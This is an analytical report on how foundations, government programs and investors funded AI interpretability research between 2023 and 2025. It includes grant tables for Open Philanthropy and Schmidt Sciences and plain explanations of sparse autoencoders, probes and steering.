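# Philanthropic and public funding of interpretability organizations, 2023 to 2025

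## Interpretability research and the kinds of money available to it

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behavior by examining its internal computations. Between 2023 and 2025, several new groups formed outside the large AI companies to do this research, with money from foundations, government science agencies and venture investors. It is harder to say whether the funding also determined what the groups studied and which of them lasted. To answer that, we need some idea of what the research involves, what it costs, and what recipients owe each kind of funder.

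### What the research does

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers write the training procedure, but what the model learns is spread across billions of numbers called weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why the model gives a particular answer. As the model processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent.

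Looking at one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: the network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and it fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions sit at almost, but not quite, right angles. Researchers call these concepts features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling them apart again, a small second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. It approximates the activations $x$ as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, each of length one:

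$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$. Training then makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The sum penalizes heavy use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers interpreted each feature by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly. For one feature, essentially all of these texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in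 several other languages, and to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic made this change without retraining the model or adding an instruction to its prompt, and put a version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

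Steering means changing a model's behavior by altering its internal activity as it runs. A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. For example, researchers might train one to distinguish the activations a model produces on a thousand true statements from those it produces on a thousand false ones. Unlike an SAE, a probe requires researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

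Mechanistic interpretability is the more ambitious branch, which tries to reverse-engineer the specific components and algorithms a network has learned. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's model Claude. Asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, Claude activated features for Dallas being in Texas and connected them to others for Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step rather than repeating a memorized answer.

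All of these are white-box methods, which require access to the model's internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, as when a tester asks a model a thousand questions and scores the answers.

Templeton and colleagues concede that they lack rigorous ways to check whether their features faithfully capture what the model computes, and a later review, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), lists the absence of accepted quality measures among the main problems of mechanistic interpretability. Funders therefore have no agreed score for comparing proposals, and they rely more on their own judgment about which approach is promising than they would in a field with settled benchmarks.

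### What it costs

Interpretability groups spend most of their money on staff. *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that a researcher needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. Rough estimates of median pay on AI safety teams range from about $150,000 a year at Conjecture, a startup, to about $360,000 at Anthropic. Tax returns from two older AI safety nonprofits show total expenses of 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. At those ratios, a group with ten staff paid $200,000 each would spend between $3.2 million and $6.6 million a year.

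Computing costs vary far more with the choice of method. Training a probe on a small model is cheap. The computing cost of an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and much of that computing can be wasted. In the 34-million-feature SAE, roughly 65 percent of the features never activated over a sample of ten million tokens. That SAE also covered only one layer of one model. A group's agenda, the research questions and methods it commits to, therefore largely determines how much money it has to raise.

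Funding alone does not give outside researchers access to a proprietary model's weights. The developer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a proprietary model, withheld even the model's size, citing safety and competition. Outsiders can pay to query such a model, but this permits only black-box work. White-box researchers outside the companies mostly study models with published weights, such as Meta's Llama series, or negotiate for access.

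A team inside a large AI company gets its salaries, computers and model weights from its employer. An outside group has to get its salaries and computers elsewhere, and an explanation of how a model works is not an obvious product. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen argue that AI safety is a natural job for philanthropy because firms have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in it. They were writing for Open Philanthropy, the largest foundation funder of the field in this period, so they were also making a case for their own work. However, Anthropic has paid for a large interpretability team out of its own budget, and investors have since bought shares in Goodfire, a startup whose business is interpretability.

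### What each kind of money obliges the recipient to do

A project grant pays for one described piece of work. The recipient submits a plan and a budget, spends the money accordingly, reports on the result, and normally needs permission to move the money to something else. General support isn't tied to a particular project. The recipient may spend it on any part of its work, including rent or research that nobody had thought of when it applied. The funder still has leverage, because the recipient has to ask for more when the money runs out.

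Foundations often find recipients through a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that describes the research the funder wants and how to apply. An RFP can influence research before any grant is awarded, because applicants write their plans to fit it.

In regranting, a funder gives individuals a budget to make grants on their own judgment. An applicant has to convince one person instead of an institution, which suits small and early projects. The term also covers giving money to other grantmakers to pass on. Open Philanthropy's 2022 Regranting Challenge, for example, awarded $150 million to grantmakers including the Gates Foundation (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

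Government awards involve the most procedure. An agency publishes a competition with rules on who may apply, outside experts usually review the proposals, and the winner accounts for its spending under public rules and may face an audit. The process often takes most of a year. However, an agency is unlikely to suggest a different research question partway through an award.

Equity investors, unlike grantmakers, buy shares in a young company, in successive rounds (seed, then Series A, Series B and so on). The company never has to repay the money, and usually no contract specifies what it must research. But investors make a return only if the shares become worth much more, and they often take seats on the board, so the company has to work toward something it can sell on a large scale. Conjecture, which started in 2022, has raised about $25 million this way.

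Finally, earned revenue comes from customers who pay for a tool, an audit or advice. The contract sets out what the group owes them, and the group can spend whatever is left over as it likes. The risk is that contract work uses up the researchers' time.

### Who can take which money

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has authors from a fair cross-section of the places that do this work. These include Anthropic and Google DeepMind, university labs at Northeastern, MIT and Harvard, nonprofits such as Timaeus and EleutherAI, and the companies Goodfire and Leap Laboratories.

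A university lab consists of a professor, students and a few staff. The university typically pays much of the professor's salary and takes a share of most grants for overhead. A lab cannot easily drop a topic mid-year, because doctoral students need several years to finish a thesis, but it survives the loss of a grant better than most organizations. An independent nonprofit has no university to support it. It depends on grants, donations and perhaps some fees, and it cannot sell shares. If its main funder leaves, it may have only months to find another.

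Some interpretability teams are part of a larger nonprofit that also does other work. EleutherAI, for instance, also trains and releases language models. Such a team shares the nonprofit's office, payroll and reputation, and competes with its other programs for general support. The nonprofit's leadership can end the team's agenda because it prefers another program, without any outside funder being involved.

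A company can sell shares and products, and it can raise more than most foundations would give a new group. Grants are harder for a company to get because many programs exclude for-profit applicants, and a US private foundation that gives money to a company must do extra checks that the money serves a charitable purpose. A group's initial choice of legal form therefore rules out some kinds of funding, often before it has any research results.

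### The position in early 2023

For most of 2022, AI safety researchers could apply to two very large foundations. One was the FTX Future Fund, which got its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million and up to $1 billion that year across all its causes (The Block, *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*). FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that morning that the fund's staff had already left. Three days later, Fortune (2022) reported that the status of all its grants was unclear and that the departing team expected many to go unpaid. Many groups that had received money after August 11 had to give it back in the bankruptcy.

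The size of the loss is easy to overstate. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, citing a New York Times report, puts the money that FTX had given or promised to more than 70 AI-related organizations at over $530 million, but about $500 million of that bought shares in Anthropic. The Future Fund's AI safety grants between February and August 2022 totaled about $32 million. That was still a lot for a small field, and people had made plans expecting much more.

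The other large foundation was Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*), and for most of its history Open Philanthropy worked "primarily as outsourced staff" for the couple (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*). The money it directed from 2023 to 2025 came mostly from the couple's fortune. On November 18, 2025, it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. By then it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, and just over $100 million had come from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

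FTX's collapse made Open Philanthropy both more important and stricter. Its available capital had already fallen, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, and now FTX's former grantees needed money too. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply under the same standard as everyone else. In November 2022 it paused most new commitments in the program areas that included AI risk. By early 2023 it had lifted the pause and raised its bar for funding. It estimated that only 40 to 70 percent of the money it had granted in those areas over the previous 18 months would have met the new bar.

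Interpretability researchers could also apply to funders other than Open Philanthropy. By a rough count from public grant records, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety of all kinds in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, spent perhaps $4 million, but it received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year, so it was less independent of Open Philanthropy than it appeared.

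### Three tests of influence

None of this shows that funders shaped anyone's research. A foundation that favors SAEs and a group that works on them may have become interested in them by reading the same papers. Three tests help distinguish between these explanations.

The timing test is whether the money came before the change. If a group took up a new method in March and the grant arrived in September, the grant did not pay for the switch. It may still have influenced the switch, because people who need funding notice what funders have said they want. The dates of the RFP, the application and the internal decision are therefore more useful than the date in a grant database.

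A change passes the terms test if the conditions of the money required it. A project grant for work on probes, for example, requires work on probes. General support almost never passes, but a funder that gives only general support can still shape a field through its choice of recipients. Berger and Oehlsen write that Open Philanthropy in its early years aimed to give grantees "substantial flexibility" and funded many who disagreed with one another. If so, its influence should be sought mainly in whom it funded and whom it funded again, and much less in the wording of the grants.

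The comparison test is whether similar groups without that money changed too. It would be the most informative of the three tests if comparable groups were easy to find, but one foundation dominates the field, and nearly everyone has either taken its money or hoped to. The best available comparison is with the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are funded by their companies. If those teams dropped a method in the same months as the nonprofits did, disappointing research results are a better explanation for the change than a foundation's grants.

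## Open Philanthropy's grant records

Open Philanthropy publishes a short page for most of its grants, giving the recipient, amount, month and a sentence or two about the purpose. These pages are the best public evidence of what the field's largest foundation paid for, though they contain little of the reasoning behind each decision.

According to Open Philanthropy, a staff member investigates a proposed grant by talking with the applicant, requesting written materials and consulting other people, then writes up the case for colleagues to discuss. Staff investigate larger grants more thoroughly, while the decision on a smaller one can depend on a single opinion. For instance, Open Philanthropy gave the company Leap Labs $230,000 primarily because an outside technical adviser recommended it.

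Open Philanthropy formally recommends grants. The money usually comes from a fund it advises at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and sometimes from Good Ventures. Good Ventures lists many of the same grants on its own website, so adding the two lists together would count those grants twice.

### The grants and their totals

The table below lists 18 awards. The last column is "all" if the stated purpose is interpretability research, tools or teaching. It is "part" if the recipient could also spend the money on other work, or uses interpretability tools to study something else. A dash means Open Philanthropy specified no length, and "c." marks a year estimated from the recipient's history.

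| Date | Recipient | Type | Amount | Length | Stated purpose | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | Northeastern (David Bau) | University | $562,128 | 2 years | Interpreting large language models | All |
| c. 2023 | Neel Nanda | Individual | $70,000 | — | Independent interpretability research | All |
| c. 2023 | FAR AI | Nonprofit | $50,000 | — | Interpretability research with Alex Tamkin | All |
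| c. 2023 | FAR AI | Nonprofit | $100,000 | — | A more interpretable network architecture | All |
| c. 2023 | Leap Labs | Company | $230,000 | — | Interpretability methods that work on any model | All |
| c. 2023 | Guide Labs | Company | $750,000 | 1.5 years | Free tools for diagnosing errors and guiding models | All |
| c. 2023 | EleutherAI | Nonprofit | $2,642,273 | 4 years | Nora Belrose's research, including hiring | All |
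| June 2023 | Apollo Research | Nonprofit | $1,535,480 | — | Startup costs | Part |
| Sept 2023 | Northeastern (Bau) | University | $116,072 | — | A postdoctoral post for Sam Marks | All |
| Jan 2024 | Harvard (Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas) | University | $1,000,000 | 2 years | Models' internal models of the user and of themselves | All |
| 2024 | Northeastern (Bau) | University | $1,095,017 | 2 years | Interpreting large language models | All |
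| May 2024 | Apollo Research | Nonprofit | $2,178,700 | — | General support | Part |
| Sept 2024 | Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | Nonprofit | $737,000 | 2 years | Research, course materials and mentoring | All |
| Winter 2024–25 | Timaeus | Nonprofit | $1,557,000 | — | Operating expenses | Part |
| 2025 | Stanford (Christopher Potts) | University | $743,500 | — | Interpretability research | All |
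| Mar 2025 | Sincxpress Education | Company | $30,000 | — | An online course on mechanistic interpretability | All |
| May 2025 | UC Berkeley (Jacob Steinhardt) | University | $2,587,634 | 3 years | Computing for AI safety research | Part |
| June 2025 | UC Berkeley (Emma Pierson) | University | $499,597 | 3 years | A study of AI models' behavior | Part |

The next table adds up these awards in millions of dollars, with Timaeus counted under 2025. The first five rows cover only the awards marked "all".

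| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Nonprofits | 0 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Companies | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All awards wholly for interpretability | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 8.1 |
| Awards partly for interpretability | 0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Both | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 16.5 |

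On the narrow definition, universities and nonprofits received nearly equal amounts, and funding fell after 2023. Open Philanthropy's grant to EleutherAI makes up two-thirds of the 2023 figure, but it covers four years, at about $660,000 a year, so spending varied less from year to year than the awards did. With the partial awards included, the total was between $5.0 million and $5.5 million in each of the three years. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $46 million on AI safety in 2023, of which interpretability made up 9 percent on the narrow definition and 12 percent on the broad one.

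These totals are minimums, especially for 2025. Open Philanthropy publishes some awards well after approving them, and that year it ran a request for proposals worth roughly $40 million.

The 2022 total is misleadingly small for a different reason. In April of that year, Open Philanthropy published a batch of awards as one entry, without saying how much each recipient got. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) originally gave a total of $14,459,002 and named 24 recipients, six of them working on interpretability. An equal split would have given those six about $3.6 million in total and brought the 2022 figure to a little over $4 million, not far below the later years. The equal split is only a guess, and the estimate omits general support for older groups such as Redwood Research, which had a substantial interpretability program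 in 2022 and received more than $10 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

Choosing which grants to include in the table took some judgment. The table omits the $45,000 Open Philanthropy gave for a project led by Stephen Casper on latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training so that the model learns to behave well despite the disturbance. This is a white-box method, but its purpose is to make the model more robust rather than to explain it. The Guide Labs grant is less clear. Open Philanthropy described the project as "error diagnostics and model guiding tools", and the table includes it because the company's business is building models that people can interpret.

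The smallest awards went to people at the start of a project. Open Philanthropy gave Neel Nanda $70,000 to work independently. Alex Tamkin already held an Open Philanthropy fellowship when it funded two of his projects through the nonprofit FAR AI. Those grants were $50,000 for interpretability research and $100,000 toward a network architecture that would be easier to interpret than the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models.

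### What the university grants paid for

David Bau's lab at Northeastern University has the longest record of support. Bau was one of the six interpretability recipients in April 2022. In a draft of the call for proposals behind those awards, Open Philanthropy (2021) offered up to $750,000 over up to two years. It ruled out renewals but said it might invite grantees who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer grants. Seven months after the first award, Open Philanthropy gave the lab $562,128 for two years. Its 2024 grant, also for two years, was almost twice as large. The three later awards, including the one for the postdoctoral post, total $1,773,217, and the lab had support without a long gap from 2022 into 2026.

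Open Philanthropy described the two larger grants only as support for research on interpreting language models. If a doctoral student costs a US lab about $90,000 a year, including tuition and overhead, the first would have paid for about three students and the second for about six. Some of the money presumably went to computing and staff instead.

The research that followed was largely mechanistic. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where a language model stores a fact. They corrupted the model's activations while it was recalling that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. The most important activations were in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name. A small change to the weights there made the model behave as if the tower were in Rome.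 The researchers credited an Open Philanthropy alignment grant, but they had posted the first version in February 2022, two months before the award date. Bau had also been studying the internal units of image networks since at least 2017.

Todd and colleagues (2023), also from Bau's lab and funded by Open Philanthropy, studied how a model picks up a task from examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, they gave a model pairs of opposites and averaged the output of a small set of its internal components. They then steered the model by adding the resulting vector, which represents a task rather than a topic, to its activations on a new prompt without examples. The model often produced the opposite of the given word.

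The $116,072 award is the easiest to trace to a result because it paid for one person. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) names Sam Marks as the postdoctoral researcher, and the amount is roughly what a year of such a post costs with benefits. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used SAEs to find which features cause a particular output. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender instead of profession. They then switched off the features related to gender, which removed most of the classifier's reliance on gender without retraining on balanced data. The grant also paid for research experience that Marks gained before joining Anthropic.

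Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* (2024) describes a project in which Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas would study how far language models have developed internal models of the user, and of themselves as distinct agents. Open Philanthropy gave $1,000,000 over two years, about as much per year as Bau's 2024 grant. The Harvard group also received $110,000 from the Longtermism Fund, which pools smaller donations. Giving What We Can describes that grant's purpose as looking at the inner workings of an AI system to infer why it produces its results.

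The Harvard group's best-known result on this question is a dashboard for chatbots. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations of an open-weight chatbot to read its estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The dashboard displayed these estimates during a conversation and let users change them. The chatbot's answers changed accordingly, so the model was using the information that the probes had found. Wattenberg and Viégas had proposed such dashboards in a 2023 essay, *The System Model and the User Model*, well before the January 2024 award.

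The Stanford award, for research led by Christopher Potts, is a gift. University gifts normally carry fewer reporting duties than research grants and no promised deliverables, and Good Ventures specifies only that the money is for research on AI interpretability. Since at least 2021, Potts's group has worked on causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers replace an internal value with the one it would have had on a different input, then check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Atticus Geiger, who developed the method with Potts at Stanford, now leads the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group. Open Philanthropy therefore gave about $1.5 million to one line of research through two organizations. It is too early to attribute particular results to the Stanford gift.

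Berkeley's two awards are harder to classify. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) gives Jacob Steinhardt's lab $2,587,634 over three years for computing, to be shared with other Berkeley researchers. At about $2.50 an hour for a high-end AI chip, that would keep roughly 40 chips running continuously. It's the largest university award in the table. Steinhardt's lab does interpretability research, but the money may support any AI safety work, so the interpretability share is unknown. The grant still addresses a real constraint on university labs, which cannot train SAEs on large models without chips.

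Emma Pierson's grant is unusual in using SAEs to analyze prompts rather than the internal workings of the model that responds to them, so the table counts the award only in part. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* (2025) explains that she had used SAEs on text such as restaurant reviews to find features that predicted the star rating. A language model then turned each feature into a plain-English hypothesis, for instance that words about quick service go with higher ratings. The grant pays her to apply the technique to prompts and look for the properties that cause AI models to give harmful answers. It also covers newer tools, including transcoders, which imitate what a component of a network does instead of reconstructing its activations.

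The research directions at Northeastern, Harvard and Stanford predate the grants, so the timing doesn't support the idea that Open Philanthropy chose the agendas. The foundation found professors already doing work it liked and funded more of it, and it kept funding Bau. Without the grants, the labs would probably have asked similar questions with fewer people.

### The October 2024 count

In October 2024 an outside reader spent a few hours classifying the grants in Open Philanthropy's database and posted the results on an online forum. By this count, Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical AI safety grants so far that year. Evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do or how they behave, accounted for 68 percent. The remaining $9 million or so went to all other technical work, including interpretability. Technical funding outside evaluations had fallen by about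 80 percent since 2022.

The reader first separated policy grants from the rest, then assigned each remaining grant to a focus area such as evaluations, interpretability or field building, usually based on the grant's title alone. The reader acknowledged that there were definitely errors. The reader also divided the grants into "direct" work, meant to make systems safer now, and "investment", meant to pay off later through new talent or better knowledge of the risks. Interpretability counted as direct and evaluations as investment. The reader worried that evaluations would reveal when dangerous systems had arrived without preventing anyone from building them.

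An Open Philanthropy staff member agreed with most of the analysis and confirmed that many of the year's technical grants had come from a request for proposals on evaluations. But the staff member said the $28 million was a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with the figures for 2022 and 2023, because the year had two months left and some approved grants were not yet on the website. The staff member also defended evaluations, arguing that they can show people what a model can do and how quickly capabilities are growing, which may persuade companies to adopt safeguards that take time and money.

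The objection about late publication is correct, but late publication can't explain most of the fall. If $9 million is 80 percent below the 2022 level, that level was about $45 million. To close the gap, unpublished and late-year grants would have had to add $36 million for work other than evaluations, four times what the reader had found for the first ten months.

The choice of 2022 as a baseline matters more. The database assigns all of the April 2022 batch, roughly $16 million, to a single month, although the call offered funding for up to two years. That batch is more than a third of the implied $45 million, and spreading it over two years would make the decline less steep. Grantmaking still shifted heavily toward evaluations in 2024, and the foundation had specifically asked for evaluation proposals.

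The interpretability awards in the table above were roughly level from 2023 to 2024 once Apollo Research is included. The reader's figure combines interpretability with robustness, theory and several other subjects, so it does not show that interpretability lost 80 percent of its funding. Sorting by title can also miss relevant awards. None of the five "part" awards has the word interpretability in its title, yet together they are worth slightly more than the 13 awards wholly for interpretability. Two of the five went to Apollo. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (Good Ventures, 2023) describes a new organization focusing on interpretability and detecting deception. *Apollo Research — General Support* (Good Ventures, 2024) mentions interpretability second, after capability evaluations. Someone sorting these awards by hand could reasonably put all of Apollo's money under evaluations, or none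 of it.

Titles are a good way to identify interpretability grants such as Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* (2024) and *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development* (2025), but they work badly for organizations that use less familiar terms. Open Philanthropy described Timaeus as using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to understand how training data and architecture determine the way a model generalizes. That description doesn't contain the word "interpretability" either, although Timaeus contributed to the 2025 review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability.

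The same difficulty appears in a later list, Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*, which includes ten awards from June 2025 worth $16.3 million in total. None of their titles contains the word "interpretability", although one of the awards funds Pierson's SAE study. That study received about 3 percent of the money, while a single benchmark for hacking ability received $3,390,000.

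### What the database leaves out

Entries in the database can grow after they are first published, while their dates stay the same. The April 2022 batch originally totaled $14,459,002. A 2024 copy from Open Philanthropy put the total at $15,700,072 and added Surya Ganguli of Stanford to the interpretability recipients. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists $16,604,737, more than $2 million above the original total, and also includes Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. Comparisons with older years can therefore understate recent funding, because grants may still be added to the recent entries.

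Grant dates can also be approximate. Open Philanthropy lists the $1.6 million Timaeus award among grants made between about December 2024 and February 2025, so it could count toward either year's total.

Training programs are a larger omission. MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, matches new researchers with mentors in alignment, interpretability and governance. Most of Open Philanthropy's funding for it came from a separate budget for building up the field, so a count of technical safety grants can easily miss it. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* (2025) records $2,321,550 from that budget for research projects by the winter 2024–25 cohort. Another $660,000 for the same cohort came from the AI risk budget.

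Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* (2025) lists a two-year award of $23,648,000 to MATS, a training program. This is more than every award in the table combined, but Longterm Wiki marks the entry as having failed its source check, so the amount may be wrong. There is no public breakdown of how much of MATS's spending supports interpretability. If the amount is right and a quarter of it did, that share would be more than twice the EleutherAI grant, the largest in the table wholly for interpretability.

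Open Philanthropy also does not publish a list of the applicants it turned down. With that list, we could run the comparison test. For example, if several labs had applied to work on SAEs and only half had received money, we could check whether the others dropped the subject, found another funder or carried on more slowly. The published awards alone don't show whether a subject received little funding because Open Philanthropy rejected it or because few good researchers applied.

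## Schmidt Sciences' awards and the pooled AI Safety Fund

Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded the nonprofit Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to fund science. It supports work in AI, astrophysics, biosciences, climate and space. Its money comes from a different fortune than Open Philanthropy's, so comparing the two funders' awards is useful. If both gave little to interpretability, the preferences of one foundation's staff can't fully explain why. The comparison is imperfect because the two had some contact. Granted AI, a website that copies funding announcements, lists a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' safety program.

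Schmidt Sciences finds many of its safety grantees through public calls. In 2026, it told applicants that staff and outside reviewers would judge proposals on their fit with a written research agenda, scientific quality, likely impact, feasibility, team and cost. It capped indirect costs at 10 percent of the budget, far less than many US universities charge on federal grants. The call was open to universities, national laboratories, institutes and nonprofits. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, companies may take part in projects in another Schmidt Sciences program but not lead them. Interpretability startups are therefore poorly placed to get Schmidt Sciences grants, although Eric Schmidt has invested in one, Goodfire.

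### The AI Safety Science program

In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced awards to 27 projects. The awards averaged about $370,000, roughly the cost of two doctoral students for two years. Grantees could also use computers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and query OpenAI's models. They could use the computers for white-box work on models with published weights, but they could run only black-box tests on OpenAI's models.

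The program was mainly about testing. In *SAFE-AI* (2024), a draft research agenda from the previous September, Schmidt Sciences asked how to design benchmarks on scientific principles, so that each new generation of models would not make them obsolete. It also asked how much confidence a test result justifies, and whether results from small models carry over to large ones. The agenda does not mention interpretability. Schmidt Sciences excluded new methods for making models safer, giving activation editing, a form of steering, as one example, but expected the research to produce some work of that kind anyway.

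We can estimate how much interpretability the program paid for by sorting the project titles in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. We count a project as studying internals if its title or description mentions examining or changing what happens inside the network. We count it as testing behavior if it measures what models do or improves those measurements, for example with a better benchmark or a statistical guarantee on outputs. Projects that both measure a problem and try to fix it count as testing. The others mostly develop safeguards or theory. We classified seven projects using descriptions and the other 20 using only their titles.

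| What the project does | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Studies internals | 1 | Using mechanistic interpretability to detect test-set contamination |
| Tests behavior | 19 | Hacking benchmarks for AI agents; automated stress tests; scoring agents' alignment |
| Develops safeguards or theory | 7 | A guardrail for frontier models; defenses against prompt injection |

Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto and Mrinmaya Sachan of ETH Zürich lead the only project on model internals. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Zhijing Jin*, they aim to distinguish genuine reasoning from memorization. Memorization is a problem when benchmark questions end up in a model's training data, known as test-set contamination, because the model can then answer from memory. White-box methods make sense here, since a correct answer can look the same either way. But the project's purpose is to make benchmarks more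 trustworthy, which was already on the agenda. David Krueger's project addresses a related problem, which Schmidt Sciences' *David Krueger* calls semantic test-set contamination, and is counted here under testing.

Three other projects are borderline. Anna Leshinskaya's has "mechanistic" in its title, but Schmidt Sciences' *Anna Leshinskaya* describes a study of how people and AI systems decide in moral scenarios. She plans to build interpretable models of those decisions, and the description mentions no work on activations. Zico Kolter wants to know why an attack designed for one language model often works on another. Schmidt Sciences' *Zico Kolter* describes his plan to train varied models and see which attacks transfer between them. This could lead to a study of internals, but the measurement is behavioral. The third project is on tracing and eliminating harmful capabilities across generations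 of models, and its title could fit either internal or behavioral work. Moving all three into the first row would raise the total to four of 27, or 15 percent.

Among the projects on model behavior, Sanjeev Arora's looks for an upper bound on risk, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Sanjeev Arora*, whereas attacks that make a model fail establish only a lower bound. Daniel Kang is building tests of whether AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. Bo Li is building a virtual environment for testing agents with automated attacks. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, reports that she will also study how much access to a model each level of evaluation needs. Her project is not interpretability research, but its results could help interpretability researchers argue for access to weights.

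Schmidt Sciences did not follow its own exclusions closely. The agenda had ruled out formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), automated red-teaming (using software to attack a model) and research on cybersecurity capabilities, but the awards include all three. Interpretability projects could therefore still have received funding despite being left out of the agenda, though the omission may have discouraged people from applying.

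Granted AI names the leaders of 25 of the 27 projects, nearly all of them at universities. FAR AI is the only recipient in the table of Open Philanthropy's grants that also appears in this list. The list doesn't include the new nonprofits Apollo Research and Timaeus, or the professors at Northeastern, Harvard and Stanford whose interpretability research Open Philanthropy was funding.

A second round supported 20 projects on inference-time compute, the extra computation a model uses to reason before it answers. None of their titles contains the word "interpretability", but at least one probably involves white-box work, because it concerns latent chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in its activations without writing out the steps. Schmidt Sciences has also joined the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British government.

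### The AI2050 fellowships

Schmidt Sciences also supports named researchers through AI2050, a fellowship program that began in 2022. It chooses senior fellows for their past contributions, while early-career fellows are postdoctoral researchers or professors without tenure. In 2024 Schmidt Sciences chose 25 fellows to share up to $12 million over two years. In 2025 it chose 28 to share more than $18 million over three years, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025). Both average somewhat over $200,000 per fellow per year. Individual amounts vary. Northeastern University's *Shi Named AI2050 Early Career Fellow* reports one early-career award of $500,000.

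AI2050 covers all of AI and its uses, from drug discovery to employment, so interpretability was unlikely to be a large part of it. The clearest case in the 2024 and 2025 cohorts is Surya Ganguli of Stanford, a 2025 senior fellow who is developing mathematical theories of how language models and other generative models reason, learn and create. Open Philanthropy had already listed him among its interpretability grantees in the April 2022 batch. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, a 2024 senior fellow, works on a related problem. He aims to bound the probability of rare bad behavior that testing might never reveal.

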